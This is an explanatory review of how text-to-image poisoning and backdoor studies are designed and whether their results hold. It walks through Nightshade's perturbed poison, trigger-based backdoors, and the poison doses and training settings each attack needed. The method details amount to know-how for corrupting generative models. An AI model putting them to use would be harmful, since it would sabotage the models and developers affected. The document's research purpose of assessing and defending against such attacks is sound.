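# Experimental validity of text-to-image poisoning studies

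## How a text-to-image poisoning experiment works

Text-to-image generators turn a written prompt into a picture. Developers train them on captioned images, and the larger training sets hold hundreds of millions or even billions of image-caption pairs, scraped from the web with little checking. Doctored pictures published online may therefore end up in the training data, and if enough do, the finished model may draw the wrong thing. Security researchers call this data poisoning, and each doctored image-caption pair is a poison sample.

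Researchers have to run expensive experiments to find out how much damage a given number of poison samples does. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) put the cost of training the first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, at about 150,000 GPU hours, or $600,000. Most academic groups therefore start from a checkpoint, the saved weights of a model that somebody else has trained, and continue training it on a small data set that includes some poison. Whether the result holds for a production generator, meaning an image model that a company offers to the public and trains on data from its own pipeline, depends on how the experiment is designed. Nightshade is a good running example because its developers trained models both from random weights and from checkpoints, and used both software and human raters to judge the images.

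### What the generator learns from a caption

Most of these experiments attack a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Training on raw pixels takes too much computation, so an image encoder first shrinks each picture to a smaller grid of numbers, the latent *z*. A matching decoder turns *z* back into nearly the same picture.

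Training the generator then goes as follows. The program takes an image-caption pair, encodes the image as *z*, picks a random step *t* and adds random noise ε to the latent. At small *t* the noise is slight, and at large *t* almost nothing of the picture remains. A text encoder converts the caption into a set of vectors *c*. The denoiser, a large neural network, receives the noisy latent, the step and the caption vectors, and outputs a guess at the noise. The caption enters through cross-attention layers, which compute how much weight each position in the image should give to each word. Training adjusts the denoiser's weights θ to reduce the average squared error of the guess:

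$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes the predicted noise step by step with the user's prompt as the caption, and decodes the result. Zhai, Pu and colleagues explain in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) that Stable Diffusion's image and text encoders are already trained, so only the denoiser has to learn from the image-caption pairs.

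This loss does not depend on whether a caption is true. If pictures of cats have captions about dogs, the denoiser reduces its error by predicting cat-like latents for the word "dog". Correctly captioned pictures of dogs push the same weights the other way, so the attack's success depends on which set of updates has the stronger effect.

Almost every such experiment also uses CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors in the same space. For each batch of training pairs, the loss rewards high similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between an image and its own caption, and low similarity for every other combination. CLIP can also sort images into categories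 it was not trained to classify. Each label is written as a caption, such as "A photo of a dog" or "A photo of a cat", and the label whose vector is closest to the image's is chosen. With this method, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using any of ImageNet's training examples. Poisoning studies use CLIP to decide what a generated picture shows. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, so the same family of models can be involved in both generating a picture and classifying it.

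### One experiment, from "dog" to "cat"

Suppose an attacker wants to poison a model so that it draws a cat when asked for a dog. "Dog" is the target concept, and "cat" is the destination concept.

The crudest way to make poison is to collect captions that mention dogs and not cats, and pair them with pictures of cats with no dog in them. This is mismatched-caption poison (the papers call it "dirty-label"), and anyone who looks at the picture and caption together can spot it. Shan and colleagues' own method, Nightshade, produces perturbed poison, which is harder to notice. They prompt a clean generator with "a photo of cat" many times to get pictures of typical cats. They then take ordinary photographs of dogs with accurate captions and alter each one slightly, within a limit on visible change, until the generator's image encoder gives it nearly the same latent as one of the generated cats.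 A person still sees a dog, but the denoiser trains on something close to a cat with the word "dog" in its caption. Each perturbed image took about 94 seconds to make on one graphics card.

According to Shan and colleagues, a small number of poisoned samples might outweigh many honest ones because honest pictures of dogs differ in subject, composition and caption wording, so the weight updates they produce partly cancel. The poisoned samples combine typical pictures of cats with captions that centre on the word "dog", so their updates push in the same direction.

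The next step is to mix the poison with clean data and train a model on the result. In the from-scratch arm, where training starts from random weights, Shan and colleagues added the poison to 1 million clean pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public data set. Each model took eight days to train on a single A100 GPU. In the continued-training arm, where an existing checkpoint is trained further on new, general data, they updated three finished models (Stable Diffusion V2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd), each on 100,000 clean pairs plus poison, though the paper's appendix gives 50,000.

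They then prompted each poisoned model with "a photo of" the target concept and generated 1,000 images from different random seeds. For objects, a CLIP classifier assigned each image one of 91 names, and the attack success rate was the share of images given a name other than the target. Separately, 185 people rated on a five-point scale how accurately the prompt described a picture, and the two lowest ratings counted as a successful attack. The four clean models also failed sometimes, each on fewer than 8% of images by the CLIP measure.

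With 1,000 mismatched-caption samples per concept, the from-scratch models failed on 92% of images according to CLIP and 98% according to the human raters, averaged over 121 target concepts. With perturbed poison, 50 samples produced attack success rates of 70 to 80%.

### Corrupting a word, planting a trigger, protecting a style

In the experiment above, the attacker wants prompts containing "dog" to fail for every user. Many studies of poisoned image generators examine attacks with other goals, and results for one goal are weak evidence about another.

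A backdoor is a hidden trigger. Zhai and colleagues used the same pair of animals, but their model should keep drawing dogs for ordinary prompts and switch to cats only when the prompt contains a secret string. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) defines a backdoored model as one that is indistinguishable from a benign model on clean inputs and produces what the attacker chose on triggered inputs. By that standard, a model that draws cats for every mention of "dog" is a failed backdoor. The attacker's powers can differ too. Zhai and colleagues assume control over the training process, and they use it to add a second loss term that ties the model to a frozen clean copy whenever the trigger is absent. With that help, as few as 2,000 training steps were enough. Someone who can only put pictures on the web can't change the loss. The attacker in *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* also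 controls only part of the data, so backdoor studies don't always assume control of training.

The same distinction applies to defences. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a method for distinguishing triggered prompts from benign ones. Its triggers include an invisible character, the sentence "I like this photo." and the phrase "beautiful cat". This kind of detector has no trigger to find if the poisoning instead corrupted the model's response to an everyday word.

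Artists who want to protect their work face a different opponent, someone who fine-tunes a general model, which means adapting a checkpoint on a small, specialised data set. Sometimes this involves training only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. The tool in *Glaze* (2023) lets artists add faint perturbations to their pictures before posting them, so that a model fine-tuned on those pictures produces a recognisably different style. The altered images are most or all of the training data, often 10 to 20 pictures by one person, whereas poison aimed at the word "dog" in a general data set has to work as a small minority of the images. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) tests six protection methods by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 with LoRA on a single protected artwork, so every training image is altered.

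Shan and colleagues tested whether Glaze, a protection method, could also corrupt what a model learns for a word. A successful attack took about 800 samples made with Glaze, roughly as many as with plain mismatched captions. So a perturbation can work well against someone mimicking a style from 15 pictures but add almost nothing against someone training a model on 100,000.

Poisoning can also aim to make a model insert a company's logo with no trigger in the prompt, as in *Silent Branding Attack* (2025). That paper measures success by the share of images with the logo and the first training epoch at which it appears. A picture of a dog with a logo on its collar would be a success by these measures but most likely a failure under Nightshade's CLIP score.

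### Asking what a result is evidence for

Social scientists have a vocabulary for the ways in which an experiment can mislead, and König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, apply it to the training of large models. They treat a change to the training recipe as a treatment, in the medical sense. The effect of the treatment is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it, for one fixed recipe:

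$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[y(\text{treatment})] - \mathbb{E}[y(\text{no treatment})]$$

For poisoning, *y* is the attack success rate and the treatment is the poison.

A poisoning experiment is internally valid if the poison caused the measured effect. The natural check is to compare the poisoned run with an otherwise identical run that contains no poison. Shan and colleagues' clean model, trained from scratch, failed on fewer than 8% of images, while the model trained with 1,000 mismatched-caption samples failed on 92%. This difference of more than 84 percentage points is far too large to attribute to a generator that already drew poorly. In continued-training experiments, the clean reference model should go through the same update on the same clean pairs, because the update itself can change what a model draws.

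Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what the researchers claim it measures. Nightshade's abstract says the attack can "completely control the output of a prompt", but if the prompt is for a dog, its CLIP-based score counts any image that doesn't look like one as a success, whether it shows a cat, a horse or an incoherent blur. The experiments in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) use the official Nightshade code but generate 100 images per model and apply a CLIP threshold of 0.25, chosen by human inspection. Two studies can therefore both report a "success rate" but define success differently. This problem is common elsewhere in machine learning. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found that definitions of what was being measured were often missing or contested.

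König and colleagues apply the question of construct validity to the treatment as well. When researchers fine-tune a finished model because they cannot afford to retrain it, they may be measuring a different effect from the one retraining would have. In an example from privacy research, fine-tuning a language model for several passes over the data makes it look more prone to leak training examples than a single pass of pre-training would. The same concern applies when researchers add poison to a finished image model.

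External validity asks whether the effect holds for other models and other data. Later papers can overlook this question when they summarize a result. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) summarizes Nightshade by noting that many concepts in data sets such as LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million pairs, have few images, so poisoning even tens of samples can bias what the model associates with a word. Shan and colleagues counted words in LAION-Aesthetic but did not train a model from scratch on it. Their success with tens of samples comes from runs with 1 million clean pairs or from small updates to already trained models, so applying it to training on 600 million pairs is an extrapolation.

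König and colleagues' remaining category, statistical validity, is about whether there are enough runs to trust the average.

### The precedent from image classifiers

These problems appeared earlier in research on poisoned image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) noted that published attacks used different networks, data sizes and training methods, and often relied on few trials and hand-picked classes. They reproduced the original set-ups of four attacks as closely as they could, ran 100 trials of each with randomly chosen images and models, and then changed one component at a time.

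The success rate of an attack called feature collision depended heavily on the experimental set-up. The attack perturbs training images until a network's internal features for them match those of one chosen test image, which the attacker wants the classifier to mislabel. Nightshade's perturbation step descends from this line of work. In a set-up close to the original, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials. When the victim's model was trained in a more usual way, with the optimiser most practitioners use and random crops and flips of the images, the rate fell to 51%. With ResNet-18, a more widely used network, as the victim, it fell to 4%.

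Schwarzschild and colleagues also built a common benchmark, which gives every attack on a given task the same data, number of poisoned images and limit on how far each image may change. Bullseye Polytope, a newer attack, succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny labelled photographs, when the victim trained only a final layer on top of a network the attacker knew. Its success rate fell to 8.5% against networks the attacker had not seen, and to 2.33% when the victim trained from scratch. Yet the same attack worked in 44% of from-scratch trials on a different data set, TinyImageNet, and Witches' Brew, another recent method, reached 26% from scratch on CIFAR-10. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many of the attacks posed no practical threat but that some recent ones deserved concern.

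These percentages do not transfer to image generators, because the classifiers were small and feature collision and Bullseye Polytope each targeted a single test picture, whereas Nightshade targets a word in any prompt. More important for text-to-image work, changing the set-up did not always weaken an attack. Convex Polytope's success rate rose from 88% to 100% when the victim's fine-tuning data no longer overlapped with the pre-training data. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 to 50,000 images, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while a backdoor attack's rose from about 6% to 92%. The percentage of poisoned data, without the size of the data set, was therefore not enough to predict even whether an attack would become stronger or weaker.

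## Continuing from a checkpoint versus training from scratch

Among image classifiers, an attack that worked well against an already trained network could fail almost completely when the victim was trained from random weights. There is much less evidence on this for image generators, because most published attacks are tested on models that continue training from a checkpoint. Some of these attacks need only five poisoned images, but how impressive that is depends on what the model had already learned, what other data it trains on alongside them, and how often the five images are repeated.

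### What the published studies train

*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) divides the training of a modern image generator into three stages. The model is first pretrained on web-scale image-caption pairs, then fine-tuned with supervision on a smaller, curated set. The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the better of two images and the model is trained to produce more like the ones they picked. According to Duan and colleagues, existing attacks mostly target the fine-tuning stage. They include Nightshade in this group, along with B², an attack that plants data to bias what a model draws. Nightshade was also tested on models trained from scratch.

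The BadReward attack targets the RLHF stage. Each poison sample is a triplet of a prompt, a preferred image and a rejected image. For prompts about fruit, the preferred image contains strawberries and the rejected one doesn't. In one version, a separate reward model learns from the triplets how to score images, and the generator is then trained to produce images that score higher. In the other, the generator learns from the preferences directly.

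In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 so that it generated hateful memes, including an antisemitic caricature, when prompted with "a photo of a cat". Their basic attack used no clean data.

In *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a method called SilentBadDiffusion to try to make a model reproduce a copyrighted picture it had never trained on. They split the picture into about five visual elements, used software to paint a new scene around each one, and captioned each scene with a phrase for the element it contained. After training, a prompt that combines all the phrases can make the model put the elements back together.

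In *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker trains a LoRA add-on with a hidden function and uploads it to a model-sharing site, where users download it and merge it into their own models. The attacker does not tamper with other people's training data. Chen and colleagues argue that attacks on base models often assume impractical powers, such as the ability to manipulate massive public data sets, and they cite Nightshade and SilentBadDiffusion as examples.

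| Study | Goal | Starting model | Clean data | Poison | What is trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, from scratch | Corrupt an everyday word | Random weights | 1 million pairs | Up to 1,000 mismatched captions, fewer if perturbed | A small latent diffusion model |
| Shan and colleagues, continued training | Corrupt an everyday word | Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, DeepFloyd | 100,000 pairs (50,000 in the appendix) | Same range | The checkpoint |
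| Zhai and colleagues, object backdoor | Swap dog for cat when a secret trigger appears | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 250 pairs | 250 pairs with altered captions | The denoiser, with an altered loss |
| Wu and colleagues | Draw a hateful meme for a harmless prompt | Stable Diffusion 2 | None in the basic attack | 5, 10, 20 or 50 images | The checkpoint, by the attacker |
| Wang and colleagues | Reproduce a protected picture | Mainly Stable Diffusion 1.4, also 1.1 to 1.5 | 842 to 60,000 pairs | 5 to 15% of the set, or about 118 pairs in larger sets | The checkpoint, by an unwitting trainer |
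| Duan and colleagues | Tie an unrequested feature to an ordinary word | SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 44,900 preference triplets | 2%, or about 900 triplets | The generator, in one version via a reward model |
| Chen and colleagues | Hide a function in a shared add-on | Eight base models | Chosen by the attacker | Chosen by the attacker | LoRA weights only |

The attackers in Zhai, Wu and Chen run the training themselves, so the small poison counts in those studies are weak evidence about an attacker who can only post pictures online and hope that a company collects them. The attackers in Shan and Wang have no control over training, and Duan's attacker can only contribute preference data. Of the last three studies, only Shan's includes a model trained from scratch.

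The choice of checkpoint also affects how well an attack works. Wang and colleagues ran the same attack on five versions of Stable Diffusion, with 10% of the data poisoned. When they fine-tuned on pictures of Pokémon, 8.57% of the images from version 1.1 were close copies of the protected picture, compared with 32.85% from version 1.4. With protected pictures made by Midjourney, another image generator, the figures were 18.14% and 47.61%. They attribute the increase to the later versions being better at combining several elements in one image, which the attack relies on. Version 1.5 produced slightly fewer close copies than 1.4 in both experiments.

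BadReward depends on the checkpoint in a different way. When the generator learns by producing images and receiving scores, it must already draw the attacker's chosen feature occasionally, because training can't reward a feature that never appears. Before attacking the model, Duan and colleagues therefore measured how often it produced each feature. A success rate from such a study applies only to the attack and checkpoint tested together, and a more capable checkpoint isn't necessarily safer.

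### The two arms of the Nightshade study

For the models they trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues randomly selected 1 million of the 3.3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions and used the training configuration from the original latent diffusion paper. The smaller data set reduced image quality only slightly. Their clean model had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 17.5, compared with 16.8 for a version trained on all 3.3 million pairs. FID measures the statistical difference between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, so lower is better.

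Mismatched captions give the simplest comparison between training from scratch and continuing from a checkpoint, because this kind of poison doesn't depend on any model's image encoder. In the from-scratch model, 500 mismatched samples produced a success rate of 77% by CLIP and 82% by human raters. The checkpoints needed slightly more poison. At 500 samples, the example images from SDXL showed only weak effects, but the success rate for the checkpoints reached 85% at 750 samples and passed 90% at 1,000, close to the from-scratch model's 92% at the same dose.

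This is surprising because the checkpoints had been trained on far more data. The from-scratch model had an average of 2,260 clean samples related to each target concept, while the checkpoints had already learned each concept from about 986,000, more than 400 times as many. Shan and colleagues attribute the checkpoints' greater resistance to this difference. But if each of those earlier samples had offset the poison as much as a clean sample mixed in with it, a few hundred extra poison samples could hardly have been enough.

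The most likely reason is that the update left out most of the 986,000 samples. Shan and colleagues continued training on 100,000 random pairs from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. If the target concepts were as common in those pairs as in the original training data, each would have had roughly 160 related clean pairs, far fewer than the 750 poison samples. Earlier training gave the checkpoint a good starting point, but only those 160 or so pairs counteracted the poison during the update.

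If the appendix's figure of 50,000 pairs is correct, the update held only about 80 related clean pairs per concept. The discrepancy makes the amount of clean data the attack overcame uncertain by a factor of two, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the attack worked.

The arms differ in more than their starting weights. The from-scratch model was trained on Conceptual Captions, and the checkpoints on much larger collections. The architectures also differ, with over 2.6 billion parameters in SDXL compared with 865 million in Stable Diffusion 2. So the comparison can't isolate the effect of starting from a checkpoint. Shan and colleagues do show that the attack works in two quite different settings, which is evidence that its success isn't specific to one of them.

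### The case that neither arm covers

Neither arm of the Nightshade study tests the case where a company trains a generator from random weights on 600 million scraped pairs, with 1,000 poison samples for "dog" scattered among them.

The from-scratch arm mixes clean and poisoned pairs from the start, as a web-scale run would, but its data set is 600 times too small. The continued-training arm starts from models trained on web-scale data, but adds the poison only afterward. Even together, the two results don't show how the poison would perform in a web-scale run, because neither arm trains on the poison alongside the large amount of clean data that would compete with it.

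The attack might still work at that scale, since a larger training set strengthened some attacks on classifiers and weakened others. A larger generator might also learn more from each rare example. But results from the two arms can't establish how many samples the attack would need.

### Order, repetition and the learning rate

Continued training changes when the model meets the poison. A simplified calculation shows why this might matter. Suppose every training step on a dog-related pair moves the model's idea of "dog" a small fraction *a* of the way towards that pair. After *m* further steps on other dog-related pairs, the fraction of the first pair's influence that remains is

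$$(1-a)^m$$

With *a* at 0.01, less than 1% of a poison sample's effect remains after 500 steps. Real networks are more complicated, since they can store some examples almost separately and a step on one concept also affects others. Still, the formula shows why a poison sample keeps more of its effect when it comes late in training. In an update with 160 clean pictures of dogs, few opposing steps follow it, whereas in a long run with 986,000 such pictures, a sample at a random point would be followed by nearly half a million on average.

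The value of *a* depends largely on the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Someone who continues training from a checkpoint has to choose this rate and the number of steps. A high rate lets a small update overwrite much of the earlier learning, while a low rate limits how much either poison or clean data can change the checkpoint. The same 750 poison samples could therefore appear very damaging or harmless, depending on the rate chosen.

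The number of passes over the data is just as important, because poison counts normally refer to the number of distinct images, not how often the model trains on each one. Wu and colleagues made 40 passes, so their 20 poison images produced 800 exposures and their five-image attack produced 200, with no clean images in between. Zhai and colleagues trained their object backdoor for 8,000 steps with 16 pairs per step, which is about 256 passes over a set of 500 pairs.

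SilentBadDiffusion also needed many passes over the training data. Wang and colleagues generated nine images at the start of each pass and recorded the first pass at which any of them closely matched the protected picture. On average this took between 32 and 61 passes, depending on the data set and the amount of poison. The first match came sooner with more poison. On the Pokémon set, the average fell from 61 passes with 5% poison to 45 with 15%. Researchers who stopped after ten passes would probably have seen no copying in most of these runs, and might have reported that the same data was harmless.

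Zhai and colleagues tracked their attacks from 1,000 to 16,000 training steps. A backdoor that pastes a fixed patch into the corner of an image levelled off at about 2,000 steps, while those that change an object or a style needed about 8,000. Stopping every attack at 2,000 steps would therefore exaggerate how much harder object backdoors are to implant than patch backdoors. Some of the difference remains with longer training, since the dog-to-cat backdoor succeeded only 65.8% of the time after 8,000 steps, while the best patch backdoor reached 98.8% after 2,000.

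Training for many passes on a small data set can also damage a model in ways the attacker didn't intend. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, one model's FID rose from 40.40 at the clean checkpoint to 46.80 with five poison images and 160.26 with 50. Models poisoned only for "cat" also drew the caricature when prompted for a dog, an airplane or a truck. Wu and colleagues attribute this to similarities between the concepts, since the effect was stronger for dogs than for trucks. The lack of clean data probably contributed too, because the training set had no truck images to preserve the model's ability to draw trucks.

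Of these studies, Wu and colleagues give the most complete account of their training settings in the main text. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of one, accumulated gradients over four images for each weight update, and trained for 40 epochs. Zhai and colleagues report the number of steps, the batch size and the hardware in their main text, but not the learning rate. Wang's training details are in an appendix, and Duan's are in a supplement.

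Shan and colleagues give no learning rate, number of steps or number of passes for the continued-training arm of Nightshade. Anyone trying to reproduce the result has to guess these settings, and readers can't work out how often the checkpoints trained on each poison sample. With 750 poison samples, one pass would mean 750 exposures and ten passes would mean 7,500. Ten passes would repeat the clean pairs equally often, so the proportion of poison wouldn't change, but training would have ten times as many chances to overwrite what the checkpoint had already learned.

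### How long the poison lasts

If late data can overwrite early data, a company might clean a poisoned model by training it further. Shan and colleagues tested this on a Stable Diffusion 2 model that 500 Nightshade samples had corrupted. They trained it on increasing amounts of random clean data from LAION-5B. The attack's success rate fell as the clean data grew, but after 200,000 clean pairs it was still 84%.

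This is good evidence that the damage survives a modest update, but weaker evidence that it survives a large one. By the same rough estimate as before, 200,000 random pairs would include about 330 related to any one target concept, so the model saw fewer clean pictures of the concept than poisoned ones. The clean data also wasn't chosen to repair the corrupted word. A company that noticed its model drawing cats for "dog" could train it on several thousand pictures of dogs, and the durability test doesn't show whether the damage would survive that.

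An experiment by Zhai and colleagues suggests that whether a backdoor survives continued training depends heavily on the content of the clean data. They planted a backdoor that inserts a landscape patch into the image whenever an invisible character appears at the start of the prompt. The backdoor survived 10,000 more steps of training on ordinary image-caption pairs. When they sometimes inserted the invisible character at a random place in the clean captions, the backdoor slowly weakened. When they put it at the start of the caption, where the attack had placed it, the backdoor disappeared soon after training resumed.

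Ordinary captions never contain the invisible character that triggers the backdoor, so ordinary training doesn't push the model to unlearn its effect. But the word "dog" appears often in clean captions, each time with a picture that contradicts the poison. Given the same amount of further training, corruption of a common word should fade faster than a backdoor with a secret trigger. The persistence of backdoors is therefore poor evidence that an attack like Nightshade would last.

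The hateful-meme experiments support the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues added only one clean picture of a dog, repeated on every training pass, to 20 poison images for "cat". The resulting model generated proper images of dogs again, and in the experiment with the antisemitic caricature, its FID fell from 91.85 to 49.38. When they added ten pictures of a cartoon car instead, prompts for dogs still produced images that closely resembled the meme.

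After the attack, Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model further on ten pictures of a cartoon car from a film. The model learned to draw the car but still produced the meme for "a photo of a cat". They take this as a sign that fine-tuning may not remove the risk. Given their result with the dog picture, though, fine-tuning on ten pictures of a car was unlikely to change what the model produced for cat prompts.

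Later training of a different kind can also weaken an attack. Duan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 during fine-tuning so that prompts about a joker produced Donald Trump. They then ran clean RLHF on varied joker prompts, and the attack grew steadily weaker. This was a single example, and the clean training concentrated on exactly the prompts that the attack had corrupted. The result is still relevant to newer models. Of the 14 image generators they surveyed, every one released since August 2025 with a public technical report had gone through RLHF. An experiment that measures an attack's success immediately after the poisoned update leaves this stage out.

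### Do companies train this way?

Shan and colleagues defend their continued-training arm by arguing that developers often update an existing model with newly collected data instead of starting again. They list Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 as continuations of earlier versions, and SDXL 1.0 as a continuation of version 0.9. They add that companies such as NovelAI, Scenario.gg and Lensa AI have continued training public models for their own products.

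These examples show that continued training is a realistic scenario. Wang and colleagues describe the same practice and design one of their experiments around it. They also note that the updates from Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5 involved further training on LAION. This comparison weakens the defence, because the experimental update was tiny by comparison. An update covering 1% of LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million pairs would contain 6 million pairs, 60 times as many as the experimental update, with about 10,000 clean pairs for an average target concept instead of 160.

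The experiment better matches a smaller company that adapts an open model with perhaps 100,000 freshly scraped images. Even then, 750 poison samples for one word would have to end up in that batch. An attacker who spreads poisoned pictures across the web can't ensure this, though one who knows which sites the company scrapes might nearly manage it. Wang and colleagues consider the second kind of attacker, who buys expired web addresses that a known data set still points to and hosts poisoned images there.

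The history of Stable Diffusion also complicates the idea that poison accumulates from version to version. According to Wang and colleagues, versions 1.3 and 1.5 both continued from version 1.2. Poison that entered the model only during the training of 1.3 or 1.4 would therefore not have carried over to 1.5, unless the same data was used again. Shan and colleagues describe returning to an older version as one of the few remedies a company has once its model is poisoned. This discards little training if the last clean checkpoint is recent, but much more if the poison went unnoticed for a long time.

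### What a from-scratch experiment costs

Shan and colleagues say that no earlier poisoning attack on diffusion models had attempted training from scratch, which they call prohibitively expensive. Judging by their own figures, whether it is too expensive seems to depend on the scale. They cite 150,000 GPU hours and $600,000 for the first Stable Diffusion, or $4 an hour. At that price, a single run of their from-scratch model, at eight days (192 hours) on one A100, would cost about $770.

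Training a separate model from scratch for each of the 121 target concepts would take about 23,000 GPU hours and cost $93,000 to test a single poison dose. Continuing from a checkpoint takes much less compute. Zhai and colleagues completed their shortest attack in under two hours on four A100s, or less than eight GPU hours.

Researchers could test whether the timing of poison exposure matters without web-scale training. They could train two models with the same architecture on identical clean and poisoned pairs. The first would see the poison mixed evenly through the whole run, and the second would see all of it in the last tenth. Everything else, including the learning rate at each step and the number of times each poison sample appears, would stay the same. Any difference in the poison's success would come from the order of the data. Nightshade's two arms can't isolate this effect because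 they also differ in architecture and training data.

Repeating the evenly mixed run at several sizes would show how the number of poison samples needed grows with the size of the training set. If GPU hours rise in proportion to the number of pairs, runs on 1 million, 3.3 million and 10 million pairs would take about 2,700 GPU hours in total, or $11,000 at the same price. That would pay for testing one target concept at one dose, with no repeats. A useful study would cost several times as much, but still a small fraction of the $600,000 spent on training the first Stable Diffusion.

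## How much clean data the poison competes with

Early coverage of Nightshade emphasized how few images the attack needed. According to MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*, published in October 2023, 300 poison samples can make Stable Diffusion draw dogs that look like cats. Shan and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion only by continuing to train finished checkpoints on a small amount of data, so the poison samples competed only with the clean pictures of dogs in that data. 300 poison samples are a large share of the dog pictures when there are only a few hundred clean ones, but they may have no effect among a million.

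### Concept-level poison share

A better measure of the dose is the concept-level poison share, which is the number of poison samples divided by all the samples in the run, poison included, that relate to the target concept:

$$s = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c}$$

Here *n_p* is the number of poison samples and *n_c* is the number of related clean samples. For "dog", the related samples include pictures captioned with the word or its synonyms. Many papers instead report the overall share, which is poison divided by the whole training set, and the two can differ greatly. One hundred poison samples added to 100,000 clean pairs make up about 0.1% of the whole set.

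The number of related clean pairs in the checkpoint updates is also an estimate. An average target concept made up about 0.16% of LAION-Aesthetic (986,000 of 600 million pairs), so an update of 100,000 pairs would contain about 164 related ones, and an update of 50,000 about 82. The shares in this table are calculated from those averages, and Shan and colleagues did not measure them.

| Run | Related clean pairs per concept | Share with 100 poison samples | Share with 300 | Share with 1,000 |
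|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 1 million pairs | 2,260 | 4% | 12% | 31% |
| Checkpoint update, 100,000 pairs | About 164 | 38% | 65% | 86% |
| Checkpoint update, 50,000 pairs | About 82 | 55% | 79% | 92% |
| Hypothetical run on 600 million pairs | 986,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

At the magazine article's dose of 300 samples, poison made up around two thirds of the dog data used to update the checkpoint. In a run on all 600 million pairs, the same 300 samples would be about one in 3,300 of the dog samples.

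The averages also hide a lot of variation between words. To test whether a company could spot poison by watching word frequencies, Shan and colleagues drew pairs of random samples from LAION-5B, with 500,000 captioned images in each sample. On average, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples. The number of clean images that compete with the poison for an uncommon word therefore depends partly on which images happen to be in a given update.

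### A small share can do a lot of damage

If a generator reproduced its training data perfectly, it would draw a cat for "dog" about as often as the training pairs for "dog" show one, so the attack success rate would roughly equal the poison share. Shan and colleagues report far higher rates for Nightshade. Fifty perturbed samples, about 2% of an average concept's data in the from-scratch run, gave success rates of 70 to 80%. Even 500 plain mismatched captions, a share of 18%, made 77% of images fail.

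Their explanation, that updates from clean data partly cancel out while poisoned ones push in the same direction, would account for some of the gap. The scoring probably accounts for some too, since incoherent pictures also count as successes. Either way, the share of poisoned data doesn't by itself predict how much damage the poison does.

The poison's share of the data is a poor guide for comparing a checkpoint with a model trained from random weights. When the attacker made the poison with a clean copy of the trainer's own model, 200 perturbed samples succeeded 96% of the time in the from-scratch model, where the poison's estimated share was 8%, and 87 to 91% of the time in the three checkpoints, where it was 55%. If the share alone decided the outcome, the checkpoints would have been much easier to corrupt, but they were slightly harder.

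One likely reason is the checkpoint's earlier training. In *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), researchers trained a small diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor in the data, and the attack worked well. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on images carrying the trigger of an existing attack called COMBAT, the success rate was only 2.5%. They argue that large-scale training gives a model strong priors that resist new fine-grained patterns. They add that the image encoder can blur a pixel-level trigger and that the denoising process tends to smooth away what remains. A picture of a cat survives both steps, so the 2.5% result is weak evidence of how strongly a checkpoint resists a new meaning for "dog". It is still a reason to compare poison shares only between runs with the same starting model.

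### The 2% result

Shan and colleagues ran one experiment that tests the effect of clean data directly. Using the from-scratch set-up, they added more clean samples related to the target concept, taken from LAION-5B, and recorded how many Nightshade samples the attack then needed for a CLIP-based success rate above 90%. Their plot covers 5,000 to 100,000 related clean samples. Over that range the required poison grew in a straight line:

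$$n_p = 0.02 \, n_c$$

The line gives 100 poison samples at its lower end and 2,000 at its upper end. This is stronger evidence than any comparison between the two arms, because the related clean data grew 20-fold while the model and training method stayed the same. If the team added samples for one concept at a time, the whole training set grew by no more than a tenth, so the extra pictures of dogs must have raised the number of poison samples needed.

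The line fits the paper's main results less well. Two per cent of the 2,260 related clean samples is about 45, so 45 poison samples should have been enough for 90% success in the ordinary from-scratch run. The reported success rate was 70 to 80% at 50 poison samples and 96% at 200. The run therefore reached 90% somewhere between 50 and 200 poison samples, or between 2% and 9% of the related clean data.

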